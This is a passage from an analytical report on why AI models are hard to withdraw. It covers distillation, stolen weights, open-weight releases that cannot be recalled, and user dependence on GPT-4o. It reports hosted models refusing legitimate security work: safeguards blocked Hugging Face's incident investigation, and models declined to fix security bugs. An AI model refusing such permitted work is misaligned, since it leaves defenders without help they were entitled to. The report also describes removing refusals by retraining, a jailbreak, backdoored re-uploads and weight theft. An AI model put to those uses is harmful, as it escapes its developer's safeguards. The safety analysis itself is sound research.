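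Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its account of distillation is meant to support US restrictions on chip exports to China, which it has long favored. It says it identified each of the three companies with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, other firms' observations. But the number of exchanges measures how much material the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic's claim that American models account for a "significant part" of the companies' progress would need separate evidence.

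Only the owner of a student model can undo its training on a teacher model's answers, by deleting the student or returning to a copy from before that training. The owner would also have to delete the saved answers, because they could be used to train the model again. Anthropic can ask the owner to take these steps or go to court, but it can't carry them out from its own servers.

### Stolen weights

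A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation would produce. The copy can run without contacting the provider, so shutting down the hosted version doesn't affect it, and the provider can't see how anyone is using it.

The best chance of detecting a theft is while it is happening, because the files are large and slow to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries a billion bits a second takes about four and a half hours. If the provider limits connections out of its secure machines to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than 18 days, which gives staff more time to notice. The limit doesn't help against a thief who can walk out with a disk.

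Anthropic strengthened its protection against the theft of model weights when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution in case the model could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Evidence about actual thefts is much harder to get than evidence about distillation. A provider can look for distillation in its own records of exchanges with the model, but a careful thief tries to leave no records, and a company whose weights have been stolen has commercial reasons not to disclose the theft.

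A stolen model may also lack safeguards that its provider depends on. Someone who stole only Fable 5's weights, for example, would not have the classifiers Anthropic relied on when releasing the model to the public.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, so it could bring a model back, but someone could also still steal the weights. Deleting all of the company's copies would prevent future theft but make retirement irreversible, and it wouldn't affect any copy already stolen.

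### Which effects stop growing

A reactor's decay heat falls from the moment the chain reaction stops. The residual effects of an AI model have no such general tendency:

| Effect | After the model is withdrawn | Prospects for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | No new ones, but others may act on what the agent did | Good if the recipient hears early |
| Memories | No new ones, but old ones can affect later answers | Good, because the provider holds them |
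| Advice | No new advice, but injuries may appear later | Partial for many injuries, none for a death |
| Text and code | Can keep spreading as people copy it and build on it | Good if somebody can identify it |
| Distilled models | Can keep improving and training other models | Poor without the owner's cooperation |
| Stolen weights | Can keep spreading from one holder to another | Very poor |

A rollback stops the withdrawn model from adding to agents' actions, memories and advice. A provider that takes a month to clean up memories still has roughly as many to deal with as on the first day, although they may influence conversations during that month. Similarly, the false tip remained a single tip for 81 days, and it would have led to further harm only if someone had believed it.

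Text, code, distilled models and stolen weights can keep multiplying after a hosted model is withdrawn, because people can copy them without the original model. One faulty piece of code may end up in 50 programs, and a distilled model can be used to train another. After a rollback, a provider should look first for harmful code that others are still downloading, since more systems may need repair with each day of delay.

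How a provider can repair what remains after it withdraws a model depends on who holds it. The provider can correct stored memories on its own, but it needs a customer's help to replace code and the police's help to delete a tip they received. If a thief holds what remains, the provider is unlikely to get any help.

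## Why released weights cannot be called back

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download and copy them. Developers often have good reasons to do this, but afterward they have no more control over those copies than if the weights had been stolen.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five properties that set open-weight models apart from hosted ones. Two of these are that the developer can't take back access and can't see or moderate how people use the model. The developer can work with the websites that distribute its model to stop further downloads, but it can't revoke the copies people already have.

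*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI returned ChatGPT's users to an earlier version of GPT‑4o. It could not have reversed its August release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in the same way. On launch day, OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and that the company would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

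### How the developer loses control

The developer loses some of its powers at the first download and others as people copy and change the model:

| Stage | Monitoring | Patching | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer runs the model | Can see every request | Can change the model for everyone | Can cut everyone off |
| People download it from the official page | Can count downloads but not see uses | Can publish a fixed version, which users may ignore | Can stop new downloads from that page |
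| Others upload copies to other pages and sites | Loses even a full count | Depends on each uploader to replace the old version | Depends on each site to remove it |
| Others compress or retrain it | Must first recognise the model under a new name | Depends on each maker to apply the fix again | Depends on each maker and site |
| Someone runs it offline | None | None | None |

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, but the finished files are only about 65 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in about nine minutes. The model then runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

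OpenAI released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to pass them on. A stricter licence might not have made much difference. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon leaked. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can also share weights through peer-to-peer networks. These networks have no central site to shut down because users' computers send files directly to one another.

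Compressing a model makes it easier to run but also harder to trace. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, much as rounding 3.14159 to 3.1 saves digits. At 16 bits each, gpt-oss-120b's 117 billion weights would take 234 gigabytes, too much for one chip, so OpenAI stored most of them at about 4.25 bits each. Volunteers compress many other models after their release. A compressed file differs from the original, so a website that searches only for exact copies of a banned file won't find compressed versions.

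Fine-tuning, or training a model further on chosen examples, produces a new set of weights. The result is a derivative model with its own name and maintainer, who may never have dealt with the original developer. If Alibaba corrects a flaw in one of its Qwen models, each existing derivative keeps the flaw until its maintainer fine-tunes the corrected version.

Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 report by Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. People had been adding about 180 to 210 a day. If Alibaba spent a week deciding whether to withdraw the whole family, roughly 1,400 more would appear. Many people start from someone else's copy rather than the developer's own files. After Alibaba and Google, the largest source of models for others to build on was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed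 copies ready for retraining. Those copies would remain online if Alibaba deleted its originals.

Whether anyone can step in also depends on where the model runs. Companies that specialise in running open models for customers know which models they run, so a developer can ask them to watch for misuse or stop offering a model. An ordinary cloud provider rents out machines and may not know what its customers run on them. Someone with their own computer can disconnect it from the internet and keep using the model for as long as the machine works.

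### Counting the copies

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that people had downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's count for Alibaba's Qwen models was lower, at 2.045 billion so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope, which may partly explain why its count is lower than Alibaba's.

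Neither figure measures how many copies exist. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, and a person who downloads a model once can share it with a thousand others. Alibaba has no list of everyone who holds a copy of Qwen, so it cannot contact them all the way a carmaker can write to registered owners during a recall.

Most open models attract little interest. In spring 2026 Hugging Face (2026) reported that about half the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. A developer that publishes an obscure model by mistake and deletes it within an hour may succeed in withdrawing it, because perhaps nobody kept a copy. This is much less likely with a model many people want.

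### Failed withdrawals

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM‑2, which they described as one of the most powerful open models. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. The researchers had forgotten toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or other harmful text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a news report saying that the company's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication. Microsoft therefore had a hold point, which its staff missed by accident.

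Several people downloaded WizardLM‑2 in the few hours before Microsoft deleted it, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had put the model online almost as soon as Microsoft released it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and published its own toxicity results.

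Releasing WizardLM‑2 without the test probably did little harm. Missing a test doesn't make a model dangerous, and the large version was a retrained Mixtral 8x22B, which was already public. But if the test had revealed a serious danger, Microsoft would have had no better way to get the copies back.

The second case involved a much older and more popular model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, which had created it, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Stanford researchers had found the previous December that its training data included hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material. People were also using the model to make new images of this kind. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that it was downloaded from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the month before its removal.

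The reason for the removal is disputed. The article's writers had been pressing the websites to act and thought their questions had prompted it. Hugging Face told them it had not taken the model down. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, in a statement included in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

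Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. LAION, which compiled the training data, released a cleaned version at about the same time. The cleaned data will help developers of future models, but it doesn't change the weights of models already trained on the old data.

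Developers still can't take back a model after releasing its weights. In July 2026 Microsoft released a small image generator, Mage-Flow, under the permissive MIT licence (ComfyUI Wiki, *Mage-Flow*, 2026). Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page offers repackaged copies, including a compressed one. Microsoft's page later disappeared from Hugging Face, and someone unconnected to the company uploaded an unaltered copy there, also titled *Mage-Flow*, citing the licence as permission.

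A website's ban can prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people. Some users had been using these models to make pornography without those people's consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised an archiving effort, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Advance notice is considerate when a company retires a hosted model, but when a model can be downloaded, it gives people time to save copies.

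### What a takedown or legal order can still achieve

A takedown reduces the number of new copies, even though it can't remove existing ones. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a harmful model, and 200 of them already have it when the main websites delete it. If half of the other 800 give up when they don't find it in the usual place, the takedown reduces the number of misusers from 1,000 to 600. Most of those who give up will be casual users, since a determined criminal will keep looking. A takedown is therefore more useful against common, low-effort abuse, such as making fake nude pictures of classmates, than against a few experts planning a serious attack.

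Legal orders work best against organisations that authorities can locate. A court or regulator with the right powers can make a website delete a model or a hosting company stop running it, and can punish a business that keeps the model in its product. It can also pursue people for what they do with a private copy, if it finds out. But it can't search every hard drive, and people can move the files to a country where the order doesn't apply. Because the EU defines a recall by what a measure aims to do, an order may count as a recall even if thousands of copies stay in use.

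Anyone trying to take down a model has to find copies under new names. Searching for "WizardLM" would not have found OctoAI's version. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare two models' weights to determine whether the models were trained independently or one came from the other. Hugging Face could use such tests to find disguised copies, though running them on every model it hosts would be a lot of work.

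A takedown can also make honest users less safe, because they then have to get copies from strangers. Whoever uploads a copy can first alter it, for example by training in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. A developer that removes a model could reduce this danger by leaving a description of the genuine files online, so people can check their copies against it.

### Testing for the worst case before release

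OpenAI could not count on correcting gpt-oss after releasing it, so before the release it tried to do what an attacker might do later. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, which assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to train a similar model from scratch. Testing only the released version would have missed this threat. On one set of questions about biological weapons, for example, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what it knew.

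The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into real laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

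The retrained model became much better at biology, partly because it no longer refused. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and, with web access, 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model. Retraining barely improved the model's hacking, and neither it nor o3 could get through a simulated computer network without hints. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

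Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. But they compared a retrained gpt-oss with rival open models they had not retrained, though an attacker could have improved those too. This probably made the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was.

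The tests also used the methods of mid-2025, and anyone who keeps the weights can retrain them with the methods of 2027 or attach them to better tools. A company can retest a hosted model whenever somebody invents a new technique, and withdraw it if it fails, but the judgement made before releasing open weights has to remain right for as long as people keep copies. Better methods and tools can make an old model more dangerous in absolute terms even as it adds less to what attackers already have, because newer open models will often have overtaken it.

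Few developers test this way. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful uses.

### Filtered data and tamper-resistant training

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. An attacker can easily train away a refusal, but would have to teach the model any biology it never learned. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4‑mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both, the two did about equally well on biology questions, so the reduction seems to have made little difference.

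Other teams have had more success. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and some of those models resisted thousands of steps of harmful retraining. In one, Kyle O'Brien's team's filter used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge of a whole area of science than for removing a general tendency such as rudeness. It is harder to apply to hacking because attacking a system requires much of the same knowledge as defending it.

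O'Brien's team found that a filtered model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A provider can watch for such documents in requests to a hosted model, but an attacker can give an open-weight model any document without being seen.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model hard to retrain for harm. In one common form, the developer simulates an attack during training and looks for weights that still perform badly at harmful tasks afterward. In simplified form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

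L(θ) + λH(A(θ))

L(θ) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the set of weights the attacker has after retraining, and H measures how good those weights are at harmful tasks. λ determines how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for protection. To compute A(θ), the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate, and a real attacker can use a different one.

Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of model, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps. Such a defence might still stop an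 amateur who can't collect the right training examples.

A developer can keep the ability to withdraw a model for longer by hosting it before releasing the weights. During that time, the developer can watch how people use the model, improve the safeguards, and cancel the release if something goes badly wrong. It can also give users only part of the weights and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without the developer. This slows the model down because the two parts have to exchange data constantly. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

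### The case for openness

Irreversibility also protects users. Customers of Fable 5 lost access within hours of the government's order in June 2026, whereas a hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it. Scientists also have reason to prefer open models, because companies regularly retire hosted models, and after that nobody can repeat an experiment that used one.

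In July 2026, Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse records of a break-in it was investigating. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. The attackers' data and the stolen passwords in it never left the company.

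Open weights also allow outsiders to study a model directly. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best then available. Researchers can examine its internal calculations and test it without the filters a provider puts around a hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues caution that weights alone aren't enough for some of this work. Researchers also need the training data to find out where a model's bias came from, for example, and developers often keep that data private.

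Supporters of openness also argue that critics should count only the risk that a release adds. If an attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or another model, publishing one more model makes little difference. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that past research mostly hadn't measured this added risk. Their finding was a fair criticism of people who had called open models dangerous without making the comparison, but it didn't show that the added risk was small. In at least one area it wasn't small, since Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

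The added-risk argument can also mislead when many developers rely on it. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 80 points on some test, and the best open model scores 50. Ten developers then release models one after another, each scoring 3 points more than the last. Each developer can truthfully report that it added very little risk, but the tenth model reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. The problem is worse because nobody can reverse any of the releases. If the seventh developer realises that the scores are approaching 80, it can withhold its own model, but it can't undo the 18-point increase from the previous six.

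### When withdrawing a hosted model achieves little

Open models can also limit what a company achieves by withdrawing a hosted one. After the US government suspended Fable 5 over Amazon's jailbreak, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws, and so did other models weaker than Fable 5, such as GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

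The government could in principle have suspended the American models as well, but not Kimi K2.7, which belongs to a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Suspending Fable 5 therefore didn't prevent anyone from getting this particular help.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the tests fairly easily. The more important limitation is that the tests compared the models only on what was in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. If someone had found a jailbreak that unlocked those skills, Kimi K2.7 would have been a poor substitute, and the suspension could have prevented a great deal of harm.

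The benefit of withdrawing a model is the difference between the harm people do with it and the harm they would do with the best alternative. Suppose 100 criminal groups are trying to break into hospital computers, and 30 would succeed with the best hosted model, 27 with the best open model, and 10 with no AI. Withdrawing the hosted model would prevent three break-ins if the open model were available, compared with 20 if it were not.

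This benefit usually shrinks over time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones. If an open model matches a hosted model's dangerous skill after nine months, withdrawing the hosted model in the tenth month does little to keep that skill from anyone. Withdrawing it in the first month could be very useful, because it gives software companies eight months to fix the flaws that attackers would have found.

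Withdrawing a hosted model can make misuse harder to detect. While the model is available, its provider can monitor requests and report suspicious ones. If some users who lose access switch to an open model on their own machines, nobody will be monitoring them. Not everyone will switch, though, because running the largest open models takes expensive hardware and some skill.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used the existence of open alternatives to argue against restrictions in general. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him in July as saying that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His example, which came from a single developer's account, was that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. For tasks like these, he has a point, since the refusals hindered a defender and an attacker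 could simply have used Kimi. But the argument applies only to what open models can already do. A developer deciding whether to release a more capable model's weights can't use it to justify the extra capability. Releasing those weights would also leave every other company with less to gain from withdrawing its own model.

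## How dependence makes withdrawal costly

A provider can always switch off a model it hosts, but people may rely on the model so much that losing it harms them and drives them away. OpenAI removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users within days because many of them objected. Six months later, the company retired the model from ChatGPT even though users objected again.

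### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. At first, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on unsealed roads. When later generations understood how traffic harms cities, they already had suburbs where nobody could live without driving.

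Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, even if another option seems likely to perform better.

GPT‑4o fits the dilemma fairly well. OpenAI could have withdrawn it in its first week, in May 2024, with few complaints, but nobody yet knew how attached people would become to it. It was then ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), which gave dependence time to build up.

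### How people come to depend on a model

Individuals can depend on a chatbot through habit or attachment. Someone who uses one every day learns how to phrase requests and which mistakes to expect, and has to learn some of this again with a new model. Other people treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 users of Replika, an AI companion app. These users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The respondents came from Reddit communities about the app, so they were probably more devoted to it than most users.

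Broader surveys measure how many people use such products, not how many depend on them. When Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025, 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Some of them would be very upset to lose their companion, and others would hardly notice. A survey could measure dependence better by asking what people did the last time the service was down.

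Developers depend on a model when they have fitted their software to it. They usually adjust a prompt by trial and error until the model gives answers their program can use. A new model may be better on average and still break the program, for example by writing a date in a different format. Suppose a company has 60 prompts, and each takes three hours to adjust and retest for a new model, for a total of 180 hours. With six months' notice, one programmer can do the work in about seven hours a week, but with two weeks' notice the company needs more than two programmers working on nothing else.

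Developers who have fine-tuned a hosted model have more to lose, because they can't take the result with them. According to OpenAI, fine-tuned versions of its models shut down on the same schedule as their base models. The company is also closing self-service fine-tuning, and even active customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. A business with a fine-tuned version of GPT‑4o will therefore lose it that month and have to find another way to get the same behaviour.

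Organisations become dependent when they let older skills or systems lapse, as the schools in the tutoring example did when they dismissed their homework tutors. Skills can also fade without anyone deciding to give them up. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients during the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent during the three months after.

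If AI caused this drop, a clinic that withdrew the AI would, at least at first, miss adenomas in roughly six more patients per hundred than before it adopted the AI. But the comparison was not randomized, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that affected the result. Liu and colleagues' experiment with fraction problems was randomized but too short to show how a professional's skills change over months. Together, the two studies make skill loss plausible, but neither measured how long recovery takes.

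### The removal and return of GPT‑4o

OpenAI launched GPT‑5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT‑4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users the same day. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from users who had lost a model their work depended on and from users who felt they had lost a person. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT‑4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

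Accounts differ on when GPT‑4o came back, partly because it returned in stages. Platformer dates Sam Altman's promise to restore it to Sunday, August 10, but Willison (2025) reproduced a post by Altman on Friday, August 8, that said ChatGPT Plus subscribers would be able to keep using the model. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports that it reappeared for them over the weekend, behind a "show legacy models" option in the settings. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), Altman announced on Tuesday, August 12, that all paying users would have it in their normal menu.

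So OpenAI took one day to promise the return and five to complete it. People with free accounts did not get the model back.

Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that he also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT‑4o again.

Replika's owner had made a similar retreat in 2023. In February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, partly because children could reach sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Some users said they were in crisis, and moderators of a Reddit community posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. De Freitas and colleagues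 compared posts from before and after the removal and concluded that it had led to mourning and worse mental health. In both cases the provider still had the earlier version and could restore it, but had misjudged how much people would lose without it.

### The retirement in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company said some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had liked GPT‑4o's warmth. It had since added ways to make its newer models warmer or more enthusiastic. Most people had moved to GPT‑5.2, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

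OpenAI didn't define that percentage. According to Platformer, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week the previous August. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of weekly users, then about 700,000 people were choosing GPT‑4o on a typical day. If it meant 0.1 percent of each day's users, the number was smaller. Most users had no paid account and couldn't choose GPT‑4o, so the share was higher among those who could. If 5 percent of users were paying, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. The figure also excludes people who used GPT‑4o every weekend but not on the day OpenAI counted.

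OpenAI gave ChatGPT users only 15 days' notice before retiring GPT‑4o. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on business, enterprise and education plans could keep using the model until April 3, but only in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. All users kept their old conversations, but a newer model now continues them.

### What happened to developers' access

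The same OpenAI page still promises that GPT‑4o will remain available through the API. That was true of some versions in February but will soon be out of date. The table combines the current schedule with the earlier one in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

| Way of using GPT‑4o | Notice given | End of access | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal | None | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, retirement | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 |
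| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 |
| API, version of May 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 |

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gave the end date for "chatgpt-4o-latest" as February 16, but OpenAI's page lists February 17. Developers could still use two main versions of GPT‑4o in early December 2026, with about six weeks left.

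Neither is the version most ChatGPT users had known. In March 2025, OpenAI said that "chatgpt-4o-latest" matched the model then in ChatGPT, and that it planned to put the same improvements into a dated version. Wu found that OpenAI never released one, so the newest dated version is from November 2024. Anyone using the API to reach the familiar GPT‑4o lost it four days after ChatGPT's users did.

OpenAI advised developers using "chatgpt-4o-latest" to move to a chat version of GPT‑5.1, then shut that version down on July 23, 2026. A developer who followed the advice in February had to adjust and test everything again five months later. Frequent retirements do have one benefit, because a company that changes models twice a year learns not to fit its software too closely to any of them.

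### The #keep4o posts

Users who wanted GPT‑4o back posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them and marked each post with one or more of ten kinds of dependence, such as treating GPT‑4o as a companion or using it to get more work done.

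About 27 percent of the posts (402) expressed relational attachment, meaning a bond with GPT‑4o as a friend or companion. About 13 percent (192) expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6.3 percent (93) expressed both. Most posts, 58.8 percent, received none of the ten marks.

Lai's definition of "instrumental dependency" covers more than disrupted work. It also includes posts about feeling respected and understood by the model, and there were 143 of these, compared with 55 about productivity. Public complaints about lost productivity were therefore even rarer than the 13 percent figure suggests. Businesses may instead have complained to OpenAI directly or paid someone to rewrite their prompts.

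The two researchers agreed on about 95 percent of their decisions. This rate is misleadingly high because several marks were so rare that both researchers usually left them out. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged about 0.51.

Lai also found that 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned lost choice used the language of rights, against 14.9 percent of other posts. The share was 51.6 percent among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Posts that mentioned lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by leaving GPT‑4o in the menu for a while, although people who were already angry may have used stronger words for everything.

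The study can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of the posts. People who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag, and some of those who minded most may not have posted about it. Campaigners may also have exaggerated to persuade OpenAI. The study shows the reasons campaigners gave, which OpenAI could have used to design a better transition.

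Wu's study is larger and also covers the final retirement. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT‑4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT‑4o, to classify the posts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT‑4o, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28 percent cited the lack of an equally good alternative. Only 2.3 percent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

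The number of posts peaked around the February retirement and then gradually fell. Some people may have got used to another model and others may have given up on changing OpenAI's mind, but counting posts doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Changes to companion apps

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of withdrawal across many products. It listed 30 times between February 2023 and May 2026 that a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI people used for companionship. For 19 of these, it analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities about the products, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. Software classified each post or comment by whether its wording suggested anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

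For each kind of language, their model is roughly

expected level = usual level + existing trend + movements in other communities + θ + ψ × days since the change

The last two terms apply only after the change. θ is the jump on the first day, and ψ is the change in the daily trend from then on. The other communities, which discuss films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, help account for events that affect all of Reddit.

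On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8 percent. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5 percent, but the range of plausible values included no increase. These are relative changes, so if 2 percent of posts had suicidal wording before a change, an 11.5 percent rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2 percent.

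The results also depended on what help the company gave. Do and colleagues counted a company as supporting the transition if it offered something practical, such as a way to export conversations or continued access to the old model. Without such help, the odds of lonely language rose by a further 49 percent. The size of this increase is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 7 to 108 percent. The increase then faded by about 3.8 percent a day, and at that rate it would disappear in ten or eleven days.

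Poor advance communication made no clear difference to the first day's jump. This is weak evidence against giving notice, because the researchers had only 19 cases and classed communication only as adequate or inadequate. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among the most attached. The experiment can show that the warning caused the difference, but losing a conversation partner in a study is much less serious than losing a companion of two years.

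The method used by Do and colleagues is better than counting hashtags because it compares communities with their own past. However, it measures what a community writes, and the people writing may change. If upset users post more after a shutdown while contented ones stay silent, the average post will show more distress even if nobody's mental health has worsened. The classifiers may also misclassify posts in which someone writes that their chatbot has died. For most types of change, the researchers included only cases that had provoked complaints, which probably makes the average change look more harmful than it is.

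### Why the second withdrawal succeeded

OpenAI retired GPT‑4o in February and did not bring it back this time, which is evidence that dependence need not make withdrawal harder over time. The company had given paying users six months to try the newer models and had made those models more like GPT‑4o, which users had missed. Usage of GPT‑4o fell a long way. Under Collingridge's dilemma, withdrawal should have been harder in February than in August, because GPT‑4o had been around for longer.

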